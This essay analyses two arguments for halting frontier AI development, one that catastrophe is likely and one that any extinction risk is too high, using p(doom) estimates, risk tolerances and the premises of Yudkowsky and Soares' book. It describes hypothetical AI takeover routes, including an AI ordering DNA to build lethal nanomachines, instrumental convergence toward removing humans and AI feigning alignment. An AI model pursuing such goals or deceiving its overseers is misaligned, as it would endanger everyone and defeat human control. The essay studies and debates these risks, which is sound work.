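# Two arguments for halting frontier AI: that catastrophe is likely, and that any chance of extinction is too much

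## The two arguments and how they differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop that work because it could end in human extinction, and they give two different reasons. Some think extinction, or something close to it, will probably happen if companies carry on. Others think nobody has the right to take even a small chance with the lives of everyone on Earth, so the exact odds hardly matter. A person can make both arguments, but they rest on different claims, and evidence that extinction is unlikely can refute the first without refuting the second.

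Both arguments appear in a public exchange from September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his claim on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

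Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, a caveat that many retellings left out but Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes. He worries about superintelligence that comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

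One can hear this reply as a forecast, in which a specialist with inside knowledge puts the odds of extinction far higher than most people would have guessed. The next question is then whether he is right. One can also hear it as an admission that a company is taking a risk it has no right to take. In that case, it matters much less whether 10% is the correct figure, because a 1% risk would also be outrageous.

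Many people outside the labs seem to have heard the admission. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds for the next generation of aircraft just before takeoff. It also explained that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI. Such a demand concerns how much risk to allow, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much risk there is.

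The clearest case is a critic who rejects the forecast altogether. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and endanger humanity. He was furious anyway, because people at a company had announced that they might kill everyone and then declared, as he read them, that they had no interest in stopping. (He also expects such agents to do plenty of harm short of extinction, so his anger does not rest on the announcement alone.)

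Coxon's posts support both readings. His remark that no other human activity poses this level of danger is about the size of the risk. His complaint about "gambling with our lives" is about who takes the risk and whose lives are at stake, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents part of his argument as a claim that private companies should not make this decision alone. He gave no probability of his own in the posts. He also did not flatly demand a stop, but wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities."

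### What the words cover

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A halt means that developers stop building stronger frontier AI, either until some condition is met or under a lasting ban. People could keep using existing models. One company stopping alone would not count as a halt, since its rivals would continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

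The shorthand p(doom) stands for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That estimate depends heavily on which outcomes count as comparable. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted, some people mean literal extinction when they give a number, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Humans would lose control if they permanently lost the ability to correct AI systems or switch them off, but they would not necessarily go extinct. All of them might die as a result, or many might, or they might live on in a world they no longer run.

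Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the same week, treated loss of control and mass death as separate steps in a post that Axios quoted. He expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and if that happens, "then most people could die." He expects the first step but calls the second only possible, and most people dying would not be extinction. A single p(doom) would omit these distinctions, which are the most informative part of his view.

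Some estimates are even vaguer about the outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and at another time a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Neither description is specific to extinction, and both would seem to cover a ruinous war fought with AI. Yet journalists and campaigners routinely list Amodei's figure alongside Hubinger's, or alongside the 10–20% that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given for extinction, as if all three were estimates of the same outcome.

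Survey estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. When the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. When the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the question assumed that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at every task. A researcher who thinks such AI is a century off could answer "10%" to that question and still put the risk for the next ten years near zero.

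The estimates can also cover different periods. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about three years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. Hubinger's number is fairly well defined by these standards, since it has a stated outcome (all humans dead) and a deadline, but it is still a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Hinton has said that all such figures, presumably including his own, are gut feelings.

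### The rule

An estimate of the risk does not tell anyone what to do about it. For that a person also needs a tolerance, the highest probability of extinction at which they would let development go on. Write p for the estimated probability that AI causes extinction over some fixed period if development continues, and p* for the tolerance. The simple rule is then to halt if

p > p*

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) credits the term "Faust parameter" to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2023 gave his own as 2%. If continued AI development carried a risk of extinction below that, Aaronson would not think the risk a good enough reason to stop. Häggström, a mathematician, declines to give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show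 that the risk is small before they release a system.

Professional risk managers use something similar, called risk acceptance criteria, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as defining how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. AI developers seldom state theirs as a probability. They mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted one developer for promising to reduce risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that level was, and for having no criterion for the risk from misaligned AI. The same assessment points out that a company operates with some tolerance for risk whether or not it states one, and this is also true of everyone who has a view on whether to halt.

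In these terms, the likelihood argument is that p is high enough to exceed almost any tolerance a sane person could have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known version. The zero-tolerance argument is that p* should be zero or negligible, so nearly any p exceeds it.

Four imaginary people illustrate the difference. The last two columns give their answers if all four adopted the same new, lower estimate but kept their tolerances.

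| Person | Estimate p | Tolerance p* | Halt now? | Halt if p were 5%? | Halt if p were 0.005%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 10% | 0.01% | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 10% | 33% | No | No | No |

A, B and C could all support a halt today, even though A thinks extinction is almost certain and C thinks it is about a thousand times less likely. B and D agree exactly about the danger but disagree about what to do. No experiment on an AI system would settle their disagreement, because it is about how much risk is worth taking for AI's possible benefits and who may decide to take it.

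Now suppose that alignment research goes well and everyone comes to estimate the risk at 5%, which is fifty times C's old estimate. A drops the demand for a halt, because A made it on the grounds that catastrophe was coming, and at 5% it probably isn't. B still wants a halt, because 5% is five hundred times the risk B will accept. If the estimate fell to 0.005%, or one in twenty thousand, B would be satisfied and only C would still demand a halt.

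Only a p of exactly zero would satisfy C, and research cannot show that p is zero. Häggström remarks that even crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe; wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but Häggström would not object if the fatal risk were 1 in 10^30. Many people who say that any chance of extinction is too much would presumably also accept a risk that small if pressed, which would make their tolerance very low rather than literally zero. This brings C closer to B than the table suggests.

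B's position is a third argument that falls between the other two. On this safety-standard argument, the estimated risk is well short of certain but far above what other dangerous industries are allowed to impose. B's tolerance of one in ten thousand is in line with an existing standard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year counts as unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, although a yearly risk of death from one plant is much less serious than a risk to everybody.

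D also represents a real position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for accepting a high risk under some conditions, and anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases has a reason to set p* well above zero.

The rule also helps clarify the September exchange. If we take Hubinger's figure as 10%, the bottom of the range he gave, then A, whose tolerance is 50%, could believe everything in his post and still see no reason for a halt. Anyone who cites that 10% as sufficient grounds for stopping must therefore have a tolerance below 10%, and is making some form of B's or C's argument, even if they talk only about how likely doom has become.

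A person's p(doom) does not always show which argument they rely on. In a short post of June 2024, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Gloor put the risk of "AI ruin" at 70%, which sounds like the argument that catastrophe is likely. But Gloor's point was that a pause could be right even at 5%, and that something has gone wrong if people think it makes sense only above 50%. Asking what someone would want if their estimate fell to 1% is more revealing.

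Two cautions apply to the rule. The first is that p and p* must refer to the same thing. Häggström warns that tolerating a 2% risk for all of AI development is very different from tolerating 2% for each new model, because the risks of successive releases add up. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 50% after 35 releases. That would not take long with several companies each releasing several models a year.

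The second, more serious, is that the inequality has no term for what happens under a halt. Pandemics and nuclear war could still cause extinction if frontier AI stopped, and Aaronson's tolerance is as high as 2% partly because he hopes that AI might help with other dangers. A halt that some developers evaded could also give the lead to whichever developer cares least about safety. By Coxon's account, a similar fear keeps Anthropic's staff at work. Gloor therefore took the key question to be whether pausing reduces the risk. He argued that if a five-year pause would cut it from 5% to 4%, the pause is clearly worth having, even counting the people who would die preventable deaths in the meantime. The simple rule does not account for whether a halt lowers or raises the risk. Because A's 95% is above 50%, the rule would have A call for a halt even if halting raised the figure to 96%.

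## The argument that catastrophe is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), literally. They argue that if any company or group builds a superintelligence, every person on Earth will die. Their claim applies only if the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and have something like today's understanding of AI, a condition that the title leaves out and that *IABIED Book Review*, a long forum review, quotes in full. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, and Soares is its president.

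They are talking about superintelligence, not existing chatbots, and in a passage that *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies* reproduces, they write that AI has not reached it yet. They are less sure about when it will arrive than about what it would do. Max Harms, a MIRI alignment researcher who defends the book in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, separates three of its claims. The first is the title claim, which the book calls an easy call. The second is that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and the third is that it should take dramatic action to stop until it has better ones. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is also uncertain about dates. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades off.

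### From training to extinction

The case has four main premises: developers grow AI systems rather than design them, training does not let developers choose a system's goals, a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and humanity would get no second try.

The book's second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". A car's engineers know what each part is for, whereas a language model's developers choose the layout of a network, the data and a way of scoring the output. Gradient descent then nudges each of the network's billions of numbers in whichever direction improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model works, but nobody wrote it or understands most of it. Harms pointed to a prediction market that gave only a 21% chance that anyone would fully interpret GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by 2028.

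Few critics dispute this premise, but by itself it is no reason to expect that anyone will die. People can shape behavior without understanding the mechanism behind it, as they did when they bred friendly dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

The argument depends more heavily on the premise about goals. Training acts on behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The book's online material gives the example of an AI that developers train to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer red barns, but it might equally come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its trainers. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, and they would lead to different behaviour only once the AI was capable enough to pursue them in some other way.

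*IABIED Book Review* describes a small 2022 experiment that shows the same thing happening in a real system. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game, CoinRun, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Researchers call this inner misalignment, meaning that the system pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The obvious fix here would have been to move the coin around from the start. People disagree about whether developers of a superintelligence could think of all the equivalent variations in advance.

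Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, and humans ended up with a liking for sex and sweet food. Once they had contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, they could satisfy both tastes without spreading their genes. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected that evolution had no foresight, whereas AI developers deliberately train for good behaviour in a wide range of situations. Harms accepts that this difference is important and gives some hope. He doubts that it is enough, because a superintelligence would encounter technologies that nobody has yet invented and that no training data covers, just as our ancestors evolved without encountering modern contraceptives.

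Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone shapes their behaviour, so they already have concepts such as honesty and kindness that their goals could form around. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. This difference seems to be a serious weakness in the analogy, although a model can have a concept without caring about it. Even some pessimists disagree with the argument at this point. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that technical alignment is hard but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and attributes the difference partly to the evolution analogy and partly to how narrow a target good values are.

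This narrowness is the reason given for being confident that an AI will want something terrible, even if nobody can predict what it will want. *IABIED Book Review* compares the situation to a lottery. Nobody knows which number will come up, but a ticket holder can be very confident of losing, because almost every possible number is a losing one. Similarly, if only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival, an AI with unpredictable goals will almost certainly have lethal ones. The inference holds if training picks goals more or less as a lottery draws numbers. If training pulls goals strongly towards what the trainers want, even imperfectly, the small share of survivable goals is much weaker evidence that an AI's goals will be lethal.

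The argument also depends on the wrong goals being dangerous. Yudkowsky supplied this step in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay hosted by MIRI, where he uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems powerful enough to be lethal. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more security and fewer people able to interfere, so an AI that doesn't value human lives has reason to remove the humans, even if it doesn't hate them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Bentham's Bulldog replied that most people's aims don't require them to conquer the Earth, and an AI's might not either. Harms thinks training works against such modest aims. An AI that loses time or computing power during a task usually does worse at it, so training rewards holding on to both, and companies want the most effective agents they can get.

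The authors expect that an AI would easily win a conflict with humanity. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins and so builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. In the book's story, an AI releases a mild virus that later causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the same AI for cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes this story as a parable. The authors stress that it is only one possible scenario, and would say that a chess novice can be sure of losing to the best program without knowing which moves it will use to win.

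But in chess, both sides start with the same pieces. The mathematician John von Neumann was far cleverer than almost everyone around him, and he could not have taken over the world by thinking alone. A superintelligence would start with whatever machines, money and human helpers it could get, and may need years of physical experiments before it could do without people. Nobody knows how quickly intelligence could overcome those obstacles. The premise is plausible, but I don't think it is as solid as the one about how developers make AI systems.

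Yudkowsky's own account depends mostly on the premise that there is no second try. People solve hard problems by failing repeatedly and learning from it. Researchers can do this with weak AI systems, but in *AGI Ruin* he argues that alignment must work on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable of killing everyone. Good behaviour before that point is limited evidence of good behaviour after it. A weak system has no real opportunity to take over, and some problems, such as an AI deliberately looking better aligned than it is, may appear only once systems are clever enough to cause them.

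Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung is the top. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not fit this picture, and that the book's examples dwell on reactor and spacecraft accidents while ignoring the reactors that worked and the crews that came home. A commenter on the post replied that however smoothly AI improves, there is still a line between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer".

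The commenter is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the line between safe and dangerous systems. But if progress is gradual enough that the last safe system is almost as capable as the first dangerous one, much of what worked on the safe system should also work on the dangerous one. Failure is nearly certain only if the gap in capability is large, or if a problem appears suddenly at the line.

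### The condition about current techniques

Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he guessed that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. He compared today's methods to the sigmoid, a fragile mathematical function that early neural networks used for decades before researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked better. In his view, people lack the knowledge to align a superintelligence, and the time and retries they would need to acquire it.

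So the argument supports a halt that could end once researchers had methods good enough that the book's premises no longer applied. Harms describes the demand as stopping "until we have better methods".

The condition is also vague, which makes the thesis harder to test. It is unclear how much methods would have to change before they were no longer even remotely like current ones. Harms himself thinks there may be several paradigm shifts before superintelligence, and uses this to argue against trusting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains models towards answers that people rate highly. But if methods change that much, the book's claim about current techniques may not apply to the new ones either. Defending the thesis would then require an argument that the new methods share the old flaw, which is that nobody can see or choose the goals they produce.

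### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that humans cannot keep control of a superintelligence by any method. He says people can't fully predict what a mind more capable than their own will do, can't follow a complete explanation of its decisions, and can't verify every future version of a system that keeps learning and changing itself. His p(doom), meaning the probability that AI destroys human civilisation over roughly the next century, is usually given as 99.99%.

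He has compared lasting control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine. Safety measures might hold for several generations of AI, but they would have to hold forever against a system that keeps improving, and a single failure could be final. A constant yearly risk would have to be about 8.8% to reach a total of 99.99% over a hundred years. At 1% a year, the total would be 63%.

Even if humans cannot control AI, that figure does not follow, for two reasons. An AI that humans cannot control might still treat them well. And failure can be unlikely even when nobody can rule it out. Nobody can prove that an airliner will never crash, yet flying is very safe. Yampolskiy also has to claim that the risk stays high year after year, but it might instead fall as people or well-behaved AI systems learn to manage it.

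Yampolskiy's argument also leads to a different kind of halt, a permanent ban on superintelligence. If control is impossible in principle, no research could ever meet a condition for lifting the ban. An alignment breakthrough that led Yudkowsky and Soares to reconsider would give him much less reason to do so.

### The risk Yudkowsky and Soares would have taken

This argument doesn't require zero tolerance for risk, which Yudkowsky and Soares both rejected in writing in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out a "pivotal task" that would stop anybody else from building a lethal AGI. He did not ask for proof of safety or perfect values, and wrote that if there were any survivors, "you solved alignment".

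Soares adopted almost the same standard that year, counting an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He complained that people who talk about safety often endorse the precautionary principle, by which he meant refusing to take any risk, even when the benefits clearly outweigh it. He called this nonsense and pointed out that ordinary engineers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else. He also thought it critically important that humanity eventually build superintelligences.

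Taken by itself, the standard is very loose, since an AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet it. Yudkowsky set it there because he did not expect anyone to stop at 49%. He thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in bringing the risk down from near-certain extinction, and that a team able to do that could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort.

Soares compared the situation to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Such a circuit is nearly as good as a reliable one, because an engineer can run it many times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, about 6,800 runs bring the accuracy to 95%. He used the comparison to suggest that a team that gets as far as 50% must already understand most of the problem.

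The comparison is odd coming from someone who believes there is no second try, since the circuit improves through repetition. A team could also arrive at 50% in more than one way. It might have a sound method with some known faults left to fix, in which case more work would soon lower the risk. Or it might have a theory of alignment that is either right or completely wrong, with no safe way to find out which, in which case more engineering would leave the risk near 50%. The claim that the rest is easy is true only in the first case.

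Both men also expected no halt when they wrote. Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not simply decide not to build AGI, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought restraint by the big developers would only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. So he was judging a 50% risk against almost certain death, which is far worse.

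If a halt is workable, someone who would take a 50% risk to escape near-certain extinction can consistently refuse that risk when waiting twenty years might reduce it to 5%. The 2022 figure therefore shouldn't be used as the authors' current tolerance in the rule p > p*. According to Harms, MIRI's greatest hope is now a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, calls the likelihood of extinction on the current path "unacceptably high", which implies a tolerance but doesn't specify it. The demand for better methods also leaves the tolerance unspecified. How much better the methods must be depends on p*, and the near-certainty argument can leave p* open only while the risk stays close to 100%.

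### Why Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom)

Given how sure he sounds, one might expect Yudkowsky to be fond of probabilities of doom. He wishes people would stop trading them. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he gives five objections:

- The useful number depends on what people do, and a bare p(doom) does not specify that.
- People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how events will go.
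- The numbers are very rough, and forcing intuitions into that form may distort them.
- Most people have no training in making calibrated forecasts, so their numbers mean little.
- In practice the number works as a badge of identity, "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the underlying facts.

He suggests asking people instead for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer shows how someone thinks the danger works. Two people who both put p(doom) at 30% have a specific disagreement if one answers "better testing at the leading labs" and the other answers "a worldwide stop".

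Yudkowsky is right to complain about the missing conditions, and they matter for any decision about a halt. An estimate that includes a good chance of governments stepping in will be too low for someone asking what happens if they don't. But the replacement question is also underspecified. One commenter asked whether "prevent" means bringing the chance of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether a policy is sufficient. Another commenter found it strange that Yudkowsky objects to the question when he holds such strong opinions about the answer, which the commenter considered overconfident.

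Yudkowsky prefers to argue causally, from the methods used to build an AI to the goals they produce, and from those goals to what the AI does. This is a sensible way to find out where people disagree. But each step can be wrong, and a conclusion that depends on all of them can be no more certain than the least certain step.

### How certain the conclusion can be

If someone finds each of the four premises 80% likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would need to be about 98.7% likely.

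The premises are probably not independent. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, training is more likely to go wrong and researchers are less likely to notice before it is too late. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the argument's account of the problem is broadly right, which would make each premise 98% likely. If the account is broadly wrong, each premise is 26% likely. Each premise is then 80% likely overall, but the chance that all four hold is 69%, rather than the 41% it would be if they were independent.

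If four premises are each 80% likely, the probability that all of them hold is between 20% and 80%, however they are connected. Correlation can raise it above what multiplying the four probabilities gives, but the argument can show that catastrophe is nearly certain only if every premise is nearly certain. Even 20% would be a terrible risk by most standards.

Bentham's Bulldog did a similar calculation in a review of the book. He listed five ways humanity might escape catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would work if the ones before it had failed. Harms checked the wording of the list with him.

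| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI capable of seizing power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Other alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch dangerous AI in time and ban it until they solve alignment | 60% | 3.2% |
| Advanced AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The final 2.6% is his probability that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone, so it covers more than extinction. It excludes deliberate misuse, to which he gives another 8%. He sees himself as a rosy optimist among people who have studied the subject, but he still called the figure insane because it meant that a given reader was more likely to be killed by misaligned AI than by a car accident.

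Harms replied that the method is misleading. Yudkowsky named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy about a decade ago. Someone can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a moderate-sounding probability. The same method can also make an event look likely. Someone who splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each will conclude that extinction is 63% likely, without having learned anything about AI.

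Harms objects more specifically to the two 70% figures. Together they imply 91% confidence that at least one alignment method will work, which sounds much bolder than 70% twice. And if ordinary training had failed, related methods would be less likely to work, since several of them rely on more training of the same kind. Cutting the chance that other methods work from 70% to 40% doubles the final figure to 5.2%. Bentham's Bulldog says he did allow for earlier failures when he set the later numbers. Harms thinks he didn't allow enough for them, and Harms seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

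Harms also argues that the list omits other routes to disaster. A single hostile AI might hold the world to ransom even if most AI systems were safe, or machines might gradually outcompete and displace people. These routes raise the overall risk from superintelligence, but they don't make the book's four premises more certain.

The calculation has another problem as a guide to whether to halt, because two of the escapes are partly or wholly halts. The 10% for never building such AI includes the chance of a global ban, and the 60% for catching it in time assumes that people shut it down and ban it. Harms objects to treating the chance that people will stop as a reason to think the danger is low. Without those two escapes, the chances that the other three fail are 30%, 30% and 80%, which multiply to 7.2%. This is nearly three times the headline figure and closer to the p in the rule, which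 is the risk if development continues.

Other critics accept a serious risk but reject near-certainty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible, but argues that Yudkowsky's case for putting its probability above 98% fails, and raises the concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible. Lawfare judged the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven.

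Harms answers the charge of overconfidence by saying that the book's thesis is about what will happen, not how sure a reader should be. He adds that a non-expert who finishes this one short book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. He attributes their own confidence to years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. That is a fair account of why they believe it, but this makes it harder to argue that a government should halt AI because catastrophe is nearly certain. Officials can read the arguments, but they don't have that experience, and other researchers who have also spent years on the problem are less pessimistic.

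A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 41% instead of 95% no longer thinks it nearly certain but may still want a halt. Anyone who would accept at most a 10% chance would want one even if they thought each of the four independent premises only 60% likely, because the chance that all four are true would still be 13%.

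## The argument that any chance of extinction is too much

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause on frontier AI, ends its *List of p(doom) values* with an appeal that doesn't depend on the reader's own estimate of the risk. The list ranks well-known people's estimates, with Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky at the top and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, near the bottom. LeCun considers doom from AI less likely than doom from an asteroid. PauseAI then tells readers that however high their own p(doom) is, they probably agree that "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future."

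A reader who shares LeCun's estimate might not agree, since a danger smaller than an asteroid is hardly a gamble with the future. But somebody at 2% and somebody at 90% could both accept the sentence, and they might mean different things by it. The claim that any chance is too much has at least three versions:

- Literal zero: no probability of extinction above zero is acceptable.
- Negligible risk: people may ignore a risk below some tiny level, but nobody should go above it.
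- Consent: whatever the odds, no company or government has the right to take this gamble with other people's lives.

### Russian roulette

People who want AI stopped often compare its development to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, one pull of the trigger carries a 17% chance of death, and ten pulls, with a fresh spin each time, carry an 84% chance. PauseAI's list includes both figures for comparison and places Amodei just above one pull.

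Bad odds are only part of what makes Russian roulette wrong. If a revolver had ten million chambers and one bullet, firing it at a passing stranger for fun would still be wrong, because the stranger hasn't agreed to it and nobody gains anything. Driving a friend to the airport also carries a tiny chance of killing a stranger, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats the drive as plainly permissible. The drive has a purpose, and the stranger benefits from roads too. Roulette makes every risk look intolerable partly because it offers no benefit, so we can't use it to judge how much risk is acceptable in a technology with large possible benefits.

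People can also use the comparison to Russian roulette to express any of the three versions of the argument, or none of them. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Nautilus, 2023), Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, came closer than almost anyone else in print to demanding literally zero risk. They observed that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematical proofs and computer programs, and wrote that with stakes this high "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" about controlling AI. No system could meet that standard, since by their own account even mathematics doesn't meet it.

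But Hunt and Yampolskiy also wrote that even a safer kind of AI would be Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". That is a claim about likelihood. If five of six chambers were loaded, the risk would be 83%. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt recalls a friendly debate about what alignment research could achieve. Yampolskiy thought it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, while Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. People with such estimates would want a halt at almost any tolerance for risk, so their case for one hardly depends on their demand for certainty.

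A forum post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, states the rule more directly: from now on, nobody may risk human extinction. It argues that anyone who accepts one such risk for a good enough reason will find good enough reasons to accept the next, and that repeated risks add up to near-certain extinction. It concludes that the rule must start now, because people who promise to stop later can postpone that too.

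The post then allows two exceptions: AI might reduce the danger from nuclear war and climate change by more than it adds, or the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by a totalitarian state. With the first exception, the rule forbids only an increase in the total risk of extinction, rather than any risk at all. A commenter also objected that successfully building AI could be the last gamble of its kind if it made the world safe from later ones. Even a series of gambles needn't end in disaster if each is less dangerous than the one before. If people accept a 1% risk, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, the total never reaches 2%.

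Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses the roulette comparison but accepts a negligible risk. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him saying that governments that let private companies play Russian roulette with every human on Earth are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell puts the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable at around one in 100 million per year, and compares it with the background risk from asteroids. For 8 billion people, that is an expected 80 deaths a year.

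A limit of one in 100 million is so low that it has the same effect as a limit of zero for anyone who puts the danger at 1% or 10%. The difference is that developers could in principle meet it. They would already have done so if LeCun's estimate were right and the asteroid comparison set the limit.

Demands based on consent are much more common. PauseAI makes one when it complains that companies are gambling with a future that belongs to everybody. Coxon's remark about "gambling with our lives" is another. Russell's criticism of governments is also partly about consent, because he objects to private entities taking the risk as well as to its size. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but can't do so alone, since competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

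### Why extinction might deserve its own rule

One reason to treat extinction differently is that it allows no second try, a point Yudkowsky also stresses. Developers who stop can start again if the danger turns out to be small, but nobody can undo an extinction that results from carrying on.

This is a good argument for waiting, particularly if researchers learn something in the meantime. But it doesn't establish how large a risk justifies the wait, and some of the harms of waiting are permanent too. For example, a patient might die during a halt from a disease that AI would have cured.

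Extinction would also end everything else that people value. *On extinction risk over time and AI* calls the promised growth and cures "meaningless if the price is everyone on earth dying". Some philosophers also count the people who would have lived later. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate, which Bostrom considers conservative, that 10^16 more humans could live on Earth. But Häggström has come to regard future generations as an impractical detour in this debate. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years away when AI threatens to kill everyone alive now.

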